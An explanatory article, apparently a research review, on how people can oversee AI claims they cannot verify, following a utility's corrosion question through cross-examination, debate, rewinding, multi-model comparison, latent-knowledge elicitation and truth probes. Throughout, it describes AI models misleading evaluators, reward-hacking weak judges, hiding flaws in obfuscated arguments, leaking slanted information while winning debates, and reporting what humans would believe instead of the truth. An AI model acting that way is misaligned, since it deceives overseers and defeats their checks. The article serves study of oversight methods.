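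These numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in ‘Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF’ valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments might turn out differently, but the original figures are no longer a good guide to the size of the effect.

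The concern doesn't depend on those figures, because the experiments with explanations show that people often approve of false answers. A study of small models with a disputed training set-up can't show how far this tendency has shaped the models people use today.

### Short tasks, lay readers and known answers

Participants in the four experiments on sources and explanations typically spent between half a minute and three minutes on a claim, and nobody judged more than 20 claims. The AI systems were wrong about a fifth to half of the time, so even a short session contained several errors. An engineer who reads AI-written reports every week might see fifty sound answers before a bad one. By then she might have stopped checking, or learned where the system tends to fail. A single session of an hour or less was too short for participants to change in either way.

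Most participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 whether or not they answered correctly, so it is not surprising that many skipped the links. A utility manager who must defend a budget has more reason to open them, but she may also have less time and too much confidence in her own judgement. Experts know more about what a sound explanation in their field looks like, which could help them find errors or make them quicker to accept an answer that sounds right.

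The researchers needed the right answers to score the participants, so they used questions that somebody could settle, usually with an encyclopedia, an article or a set of tests. Some questions were hard for the participants, who had little time or no access to the full text, and in that respect they resemble hard-to-verify claims. But a passage somewhere always contained the answer, and participants who missed it could have found it with more effort, whereas the utility's staff have no such passage for the claim about stray current.

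## Questioning the model when no source or test exists

The water utility's staff can't look up or test claim 4, that stray current is the main cause of the corrosion in their pipes. They can question the model that made the claim, have a second model argue against the claim or look for faults in it, or put the same question to several models and compare the answers. All of these options produce more AI-written text, which is useful as evidence only if it would probably be different were the claim false.

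### Cross-examining one model

The manager should first write down the claim, such as "stray current caused most of the corrosion on the pipes that burst last year", because a model can shift from "the main cause" to "a contributing factor" during questioning without anyone noticing. She then asks for the argument as a numbered list of steps and looks for steps she can check against evidence outside the conversation. If one step is that the worst corrosion is near the tram line, she can mark last year's bursts on a map. She can also ask the model what the repair log would show if acidic soil were the cause, and then read the log.

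The overseer cannot check some of the model's other steps. If she has never seen any other pits, she cannot judge the claim that "pits of this shape usually come from stray current". The model also controls which evidence gets her attention. Zhang and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which people questioned a single human adviser and made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

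Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol in which the overseer judges a claim by checks, not by her impression of the conversation. She fixes the claim, the records she will check it against and the highest chance of false acceptance she will tolerate, such as 5%. In each round she chooses a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. For example, she can draw a step of the argument at random. She rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

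Passed checks add to an evidence score that starts at 1. Suppose a false claim would pass a properly executed check with probability at most *q*, and the overseer executes checks properly with probability at least *c*. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Each pass multiplies the score by 1/*p*, and a failure reduces it to zero. The overseer accepts the claim once the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. If the claim is false, the model passes each round with probability at most *p*, so the score doesn't rise on average. Because the score also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the overseer has asked. She can ask other questions too, but they don't affect the score.

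### How many steps to check

Suppose the model's argument has 50 steps, one of them is wrong, and the manager never misjudges a step. If she checks one step at random, she has a 98% chance of missing the error. If she picks from all 50 steps each time, she needs 149 passed checks to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%, so she would do better to read the whole argument. Even if she never repeated a step, she would have to check 48. But if a false claim always required errors in at least a quarter of the steps, 11 random checks would be enough, because the chance of missing every error would be at most about 4% (0.75¹¹).

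Mistakes by the manager make this harder. If she judges each step correctly 99% of the time, 11 checks are still enough, and a sound argument has at least an 89% chance of being accepted. If she is right only 90% of the time, she needs 12 checks, and that minimum chance falls to 28%.

A false claim about corrosion won't necessarily cause errors in a quarter of the steps. The whole argument might depend on one step, such as "the soil is not acidic enough to matter". All 50 steps could also be true without together supporting the conclusion. And people may not judge single steps reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

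The guarantee covers claims that are definitely true or false and that a person can check piece by piece. For claim 4, the manager can follow the same routine, but she can't calculate her chance of being wrong.

### A trial with models asking the questions

No one has yet tested the protocol with human questioners. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. The questioning model did not use the evidence score, so the simulations test questioning in general but not the guarantee. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set written by specialists. The table shows how often the questioner accepted an answer that the other model had never changed.

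| Questions | Answering model | Questioning model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

Haiku was a useful questioner on the first set. On the harder set, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. The utility's staff would be in the same position with claim 4.

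In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs, and in 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are low, but they come from the set of questions on which Haiku did well.

### Debate between two models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers, replying to each other over several rounds, and a judge then chooses between the answers. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

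Debate can also reduce how much a judge has to check. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a large change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

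A debate about claim 4 might go equally well. The model arguing for acidic soil could point out that pipes far from the tram line corroded just as fast. If its opponent replied that those pipes were older, the manager could look up when the utility laid them. But if the debate depended on what causes pits of a certain shape, she still couldn't decide.

Most experiments compare debate with a setup in which the judge questions a single adviser, which argues for a randomly chosen answer and so is wrong half the time. Short debates in 2022 didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023, people debated questions about a story that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. In 2024, debates between models also helped weaker judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In another study that year, where debaters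 had no such advantage, debate did not consistently improve on judges answering the question themselves.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. GPT-4o, since overtaken by other models, played the debaters and the adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and claims about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

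| Experiment | What the judges got | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. But accuracy after debate in the second experiment was only 57.6%, and with about 90 people judging debates, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. In the first experiment, people's confidence after a debate had a Brier score of 0.231 (lower is better), barely better than the 0.25 baseline they would have got by always saying 50%. After talking to one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than that baseline.

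The comparison also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of those with a wrong one. If judges behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70.1% for debate. They would do better with a single adviser than with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the overseer has little reason to trust the model on the question. When claims are hard to verify, she often can't tell how much to trust it, because nobody has been able to score its earlier answers.

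Having several judges may help. Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, and the groups were right 45.8% of the time before a debate and 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. The utility could therefore have several staff read the same debate and vote separately, but if they did as well as these groups, they would still be wrong about a third of the time.

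Debate was less reliable when models did the judging. When Carro and colleagues tested judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. One possible explanation, from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), is that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper's data fit this idea, although part of the benefit it first measured came from instructions that made the judge too suspicious when working without a critic.

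### Asking a model for faults

The manager can get some of the benefit of debate with less reading by asking a second model for the most serious fault in the argument and then checking that fault. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Failure to find a fault is weaker evidence, since the second model may lack the knowledge needed to find one. A model told to find faults will also produce objections to a sound argument.

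In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used critiques to train a model. The model solved maths problems and, under different instructions, argued that its own solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each solution after reading the critique. The researchers kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as training continued. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

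The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and the judge, which favoured long texts, sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques over a limit of up to 150 words, but the limit also left the critic too little room to explain a complicated fault. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Growing length is easy to spot, but developers might not notice a critic exploiting a subtler weakness in the judge on problems with no known answer.

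### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debate can fail even when the judge is careful and one of the debaters is honest. Suppose a dishonest model supports claim 4 with a long argument in 50 parts, one of which is false, and writes it so that no part looks worse than the others. The honest opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false part. If it says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge learns nothing, because a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument.

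Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It appeared in experiments, described by Beth Barnes in 2020, that were not designed to produce it. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and others avoids it by making the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge. But this gives up debate's main advantage, which is that most of the argument never has to be written out.

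In prover-estimator debate, a newer proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability to dispute and state whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way until it reaches something a person can judge.

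In the 50-part argument, an estimator could account for a possible hidden flaw by giving every part a 98% probability of being true. If the parts are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion has only a 36% chance of being true (0.98⁵⁰). To win, the prover would have to show that particular probabilities are wrong. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't do this reliably, so the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

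The same reply would defeat a sound argument of this shape, so the method has to assume stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not change the verdict on the whole argument. A chain of 50 necessary steps is unstable. If an argument instead rests on ten independent pieces of evidence, any six of which would be enough, its conclusion is still more than 99.99% likely when each piece is 98% likely to hold, so it is stable.

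Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument it can fully support will win, and that an honest estimator using about as much computation as a dishonest prover can beat it on average, even if the argument is unstable. The method therefore errs on the side of caution by rejecting true claims that only a delicate argument can support. The theorems concern idealised debaters and assume that the final human judgments are right. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability wrongly. The result gives the utility reason to ask for several separate lines of evidence about stray current and to be wary of a single long chain of reasoning.

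### Rewinding a model

The theory of debate assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* removes this assumption by letting the overseer return a model to an earlier state, which she couldn't do with a person. She saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one. The second answer can't depend on the first question because the restored model has no record of it. Police get a similar advantage by questioning witnesses in separate rooms.

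Suppose a computation relies on many small judgments. The model first works out a claimed answer for each. The overseer then rewinds the model to that point each time she asks about one, so it cannot adjust its answers to her questions. Other parts of the protocol confirm that the claimed answers lead to the claimed result. The overseer compares a random sample of the claimed answers with the real judgments.

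A small sample is enough if the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if some fixed share of the judgments changed. If that share is a quarter, a false result requires more than a quarter of the claimed answers to be wrong, and 11 checks are enough for a 5% limit, as in the 50-step argument. In a test based on recognising handwritten digits, the overseer's program checked about 76 judgments, while the largest computation used 67 million. The program's chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only when the computation used more than about seven million judgments.

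The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't rewind, such as a file or a website. It also requires a computation that somebody has written out exactly, so it can't be applied to claim 4. The manager can only approximate it there by asking about different parts of the argument in separate conversations, as she would to test a forecast for contradictions.

### Comparing several models

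She can also put the question to models from different developers, without showing them the first answer, and see whether their answers agree. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested how well this identifies wrong answers, using pairs of small open models. One method compares the two models' answers. Another gives the first model's answer to the second model and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to those words, which is called its "surprise". A third uses only the first model and measures how much its answers vary in meaning over ten attempts. The table shows the average AUROC for each method.

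| Task | Second model's answer differs | Second model's surprise | First model's answers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Trivia with a text to read (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Comparing answers worked best in maths, where a calculation can go wrong in many ways. Measuring surprise takes much less computing, but it was little better than guessing on maths, and it can lower a right answer's score because of unusual wording. On multiple-choice questions, a second model of the same size from another developer was as useful as a much stronger one. On trivia, the second model needed to have learned more facts than the first.

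All these methods fail when the models make the same mistakes. For one pair of models with nearly equal scores on trivia, the AUROC for surprise fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to similar gaps in the two models' knowledge. The first model's own uncertainty still scored 0.85 on the same questions.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when their errors overlap. Suppose each model gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If half of each model's errors occur on the same questions, that figure falls to 87.5%. If all of them do, it falls to 80%, the same as for either model alone.

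For claim 4, models trained on the same engineering texts may all exaggerate the importance of stray current. Their agreement would then be little better evidence than one model's answer. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one model must be wrong and the manager can ask each what evidence would settle the question.

### Persuasion and slanted evidence

These methods all become less reliable if models can persuade people of wrong answers. In the COVID-19 experiment, a correct adviser was more persuasive, changing the minds of 74.7% of the people who had started with the wrong answer, but a wrong adviser still persuaded 50.7% of those who had started with the right one. Among people with mainstream views, who had more often been right at the start, a wrong adviser persuaded 60.5% of those who had started with the right answer.

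People were much harder to mislead when the adviser had an opponent. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates, even though every debate included a model arguing for the wrong answer.

Models can talk each other out of the right answer too. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer gave it up only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and the wrong one 25.8% of the time. The difference was clearer in panels of seven. An overseer who wants models to discuss a claim should therefore choose models from several developers.

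A debater can also mislead without losing the debate or making a false statement. Suppose stray current is the main cause. The model arguing for it could pick only examples in which one company's product solved the problem. The manager would reach the right verdict about the cause but also come away with a favourable view of the company, even though nobody had debated the company's merits.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of this. The debater estimates a probability at each step, and the rules tolerate small errors because such errors don't affect the verdict. By always erring in a chosen direction, the debater can convey information about a question that is not under debate and still win. Each step reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The paper measures how much information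 the record contains, not whether a judge would absorb it or come to believe something false.

A partial remedy is to have the opposing debater look for errors that lean the same way over many steps. This leaves less room for a persistent slant but gives the judge more work. In ordinary language, there is no exact probability against which to check a choice of examples. The manager could ask a second model which relevant facts the first one left out, but she could not tell whether its list was complete.

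## Why training on checkable answers does not settle the uncheckable ones

The utility's staff can't judge claim 4, but the model's developer may have records of many other corroded pipes that engineers dug up and examined. If the developer rewards the model for naming the right cause in those cases, the model might also learn to name the right cause for pipes that nobody has dug up. Many plans for supervising models on hard-to-verify claims rely on this kind of transfer.

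### What Alice will say and what she is thinking

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what Alice will say next. The developer can check each prediction by waiting for her to speak, so what she will say is accessible information. To predict her well, the model may also have to represent what she is thinking. Her thoughts are inaccessible information, because nobody can check a statement about them by waiting.

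Information counts as accessible if an overseer can check it directly, or if a model trained on things she can check would also report it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict events a day ahead might also predict them a month ahead, if it has learned how events develop. Training on checkable answers seems less likely to make a model report a person's thoughts correctly, because the model would need an extra way to put its representation of those thoughts into words, and no reward would depend on whether the words were right.

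An overseer who can't check a model's answers to some questions also can't check whether training on checkable answers carried over to them, so she needs some other reason to believe it did. Some of these questions may also have no definite answer. For example, if Alice has no settled opinion of her job, there is no opinion for the model to withhold.

The developer could still reward statements about Alice's thoughts for being plausible and consistent with her behaviour. But a model could earn that reward by predicting what the developer would find most believable, regardless of what Alice was thinking.

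### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might end with the diamond stolen and the camera showing fake footage. To predict that footage correctly, the system has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is information a model has about things its overseers cannot observe.

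The developer adds a second output, called a reporter, to the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can reliably mark its answers only in simple cases, so the developer trains it on those. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that might result. The direct translator converts the system's own representation of the vault into human terms. For example, if the system represents what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether its location is inside the vault. The human simulator works out, from the actions and the video alone, what a person who saw them would believe.

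The table gives four invented cases and each reporter's answer to whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| Stage | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training | A thief carries the diamond out | An empty stand | No | No |
| Training | A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photo of it over the lens | The edges of a photo | No | No |
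| Later | A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera perfect fake footage | The diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters get perfect scores in training. Adding any number of cases that people judge correctly would not distinguish them, because their answers differ only on cases that people would misjudge.

Mistakes in the marking favour the human simulator. If people mark 10 of 1,000 cases wrongly and the simulator predicts those mistakes, it scores 100% and the direct translator scores 99%. If engineers tend to blame stray current whenever a tram line is nearby, training on their verdicts rewards a model for doing the same.

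*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also produced Christiano and colleagues' report, considers a way to penalise the human simulator. Developers would reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. A human simulator ignores most of that state, so its answers should change less. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary a lot without being more honest.

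Nobody knows whether training would tend to produce the direct translator or the reporter that predicts what people would believe. The direct translator seems to have less to do, since it doesn't have to make that prediction. But to report honestly, it still has to consider its audience when it chooses which true things to mention and how precisely, so it may not save much work. If the system represents the world very differently from people, translation could even be harder.

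### A theorem about feedback on behaviour

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about rainfall against the report, but not its answers about sunshine, which nobody measured. The system may still be able to infer sunshine from the other readings. In a causal diagram of the example, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements but not to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe.

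An answer is honest here if the system considers it the most probable one. Honest answers can be wrong, but Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system is capable enough and its information determines the answer, its honest answers are the true ones. In that case, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty, as long as the answers are marked correctly.

Suppose the developers judge whether the sun is shining from temperature alone, and happen to be right on every day in the training data. A system that reports the truth would earn the same reward on those days as one that reports what the developers will conclude. On a cold, bright day after training, the truthful system would answer that the sun is shining, and the other would answer that it isn't.

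The impossibility theorem covers any case like this. It assumes that the evaluator (whoever marks the answers) makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. It also assumes that, for all the developers know, the training method might produce any system that earns the highest possible reward throughout training. One such system always gives the evaluator's answer, even when it is wrong, so training might produce that system.

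A companion theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Under some technical conditions, every system that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer when its own best guess differs.

The main theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that developers have no reason to expect one of two equally rewarded systems over the other. It follows almost immediately that they can't be certain of getting the honest one. The paper's abstract omits this assumption when it states that no training strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest system with certainty, so the result sounds broader than it is.

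The theorem also doesn't show how likely training is to go wrong. A teacher who only marks exam papers can't be certain that a student has learned physics and not just the teacher's opinions about physics, yet most students with good marks have learned some physics. Training may work similarly well for models. The theorem doesn't apply to training methods that favour honest systems, for example because those systems are simpler, or to methods that use a model's internals, such as probes. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback based on internals in future work.

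Their setting is simpler than real oversight in one important way because the system and its developers represent the world with the same variables. If a system's concepts matched no human ones, even defining an honest answer might be hard.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can partly test whether training on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones by training models on easy questions and then giving them hard ones whose answers the researchers know. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed and often contradictory. In a 2024 study by Peter Hase and others, models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Another study that year found that training on easy questions doesn't necessarily help a model answer hard ones,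 but that a model trained to grade answers to easy questions can also grade answers to hard ones. An overseer could use such a grader to supervise other models.

Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by difficulty using the past results of thousands of models on six sets of questions. They gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen to fit those results as well as possible if

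chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. The researchers divided each set of questions into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained seven small open models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other groups.

Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. As the difference in difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but results dropped quickly in the harder half. With school maths, the training transferred moderately well in one family of models and hardly at all in another.

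These results don't transfer directly to oversight, because they rank questions by how hard models find them. Kordi and colleagues found that this ranking has little to do with how hard people find the questions, and they suggest that earlier studies' results looked better because their "hard" questions included many that models find easy. An overseer most needs help with questions that the model can answer but people can't check. If a question is too hard for the model as well, the model has no latent knowledge of the answer for training to bring out.

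The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on planning problems and similar tasks, training models on small problems and testing them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used a stronger model to teach student models, and those trained only on very easy or very hard maths generally did worse than those trained on a mixture. Developers should therefore include some hard questions when they can mark them, but for hard-to-verify claims they often can't.

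### Learning from a weak supervisor

Another approach, called weak-to-strong generalisation, is to have a weak supervisor label all the questions, including hard ones it often gets wrong, and train a stronger model on those labels in the hope that it will improve on them. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than its supervisor, and with an adjusted training method it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. One explanation is that GPT-4 learned from the labels which task to do, and then did it using abilities it already had.

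Researchers usually measure success by how much of the gap the stronger model closes. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the stronger model would be right 90% of the time after training on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A stronger model that reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels has closed half of it.

People's errors may be harder to overcome than a small model's, because a large model has learned from a great deal of human writing and may be able to predict the mistakes people make. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested human labels on a task that a model could already do much better than people. Five people labelled 48 examples and got 53.8% right. When the model was given these labelled examples, it fell short of the accuracy it was capable of.

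That paper's method uses no human labels. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. To show the method's limits, the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun, and asked only which of two poems was better. The method failed because nothing in the question would lead a model to judge the poems by whether they mention the sun. An overseer who uses such a method on factual claims has to hope that the most prominent difference the model represents between the statements is whether they are true.

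*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that use no labels with methods that learn from an easy task, such as judging whether one number is larger than another.

In one test, a model had to identify the correct solution to a school maths problem, given a prompt in which a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In another, a model had to judge political statements that varied in accuracy and in whether they leaned left or right. Even when the model was asked about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning.

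The researchers also tested whether the methods could detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or even 100% harmless, as they might be in practice. A final test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which should have received middling scores because they have no agreed answer. No method reliably did well across these tests, and combining several helped only partly. The tests used older open models that answered without a chain of thought, so newer systems might do better.

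The maths test with the character is a simple version of the vault problem. A method that follows the character's opinion gives right answers as long as the character is right, and an overseer who shares that opinion would not notice when the method stopped working.

### Marking answers and understanding the system

Some researchers conclude that evaluating a model from outside can't replace understanding how it works. In one thought experiment, a society has machine learning but has never discovered Newton's laws. Its scientists train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions accurately. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, so they reward the model for short, plausible explanations. None of them knows the right explanation, so the model earns its reward by persuading them. On this view, only by examining how the model produces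 its explanation can they find out whether it is reporting what it has learned.

Advocates of this argument point out that engineers design most machines, such as aeroplanes, from parts they understand, whereas machine learning searches for a network that scores well. They would like AI developers to rely more on design.

Critics reply that search currently produces far better AI systems than design does, though AI systems might become good designers. Design may not remove the problem either, because developers could understand every part of a system when they switch it on and still have no idea what it later learns from reading a library of books.

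The example of the planets is also doubtful. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well without any theory of gravity, so a model that does the same may contain no laws of motion to extract. Similarly, a model could use the age and location of the utility's pipes to predict which ones will burst, without representing what corrodes them. No method of questioning or inspecting that model would reveal the cause.

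### Estimating behaviour from a model's structure

ARC no longer works mainly on reporters. A visitor describes the change in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the new goal of doing better than random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and assuming it behaves similarly on the rest. It is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

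In an overview, a researcher at ARC explains the alternative, called mechanistic estimation. It works from a description of the computation, such as the network's weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The researcher's example uses the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

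Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 540 even cases and 460 odd ones, for a total of +80. Sampling divides this by 1,000 and gives an average of 0.08. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that even and odd cases are equally common and unrelated to each other, which makes the expected average zero. Under that assumption, each number checked is evidence only about itself, so the estimate divides the total of 80 by a billion and stays almost exactly zero. The true average is also very close to zero.

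Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. ARC expects that whenever this happens, some structure explains the error, and that researchers can add this structure to the estimate.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimate at least as good as sampling, averaged over random networks of that type. For one simple type, ARC has an algorithm that estimates a network's average output better than sampling does, by calculating how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. Jacob Hilton has announced a public contest to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes in the later rounds.

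Overseers need estimates for trained networks, whose weights are far from random. ARC hopes to watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. Studying the network only after training may not work, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If the plan worked, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without seeing it cause one, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

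The researcher calls many of the ideas about finding structure half-baked and writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that explaining anything interesting about a model would require dividing limited effort among everything that needs explaining, which seemed extremely hard. A later reply to him says the plan has since become much more concrete and no longer seems to need this step.

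Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of ARC's programme closest to the vault problem. It would flag outcomes that look good for the wrong reason, such as a diamond that appears on camera only because someone faked the footage. The researcher can't yet explain how the method would work, and ARC has mostly put it aside while studying how to estimate a network's behaviour.

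## Reading correctness from a model's activations

Developers can train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and then use it to check other statements. Building a probe requires access to the activations, so outsiders can build them for open models but usually not for commercial ones. It doesn't require a theory of how the model works.

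### Building a truth probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed a standard method. They ran 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, through a model. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. They kept only the numbers for the last token, the full stop, because by that point the model has processed the whole sentence. They then trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the sentences.

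If *h* is the list of numbers for one sentence and *μ* is the average list over the training sentences, the probe computes

chance that the sentence is true = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*), where *s* = *w* · (*h* − *μ*)

Here *w* is a list of 4,096 weights. The probe multiplies each weight by the matching number in *h* − *μ* and adds up the results to get *s*. As in the formula for question difficulty, a score of 0 gives a 50% chance, and higher scores give higher chances. Training adjusts *w*, but not the model, until true sentences get high scores and false ones get low scores. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because moving the activations in that direction raises the score.

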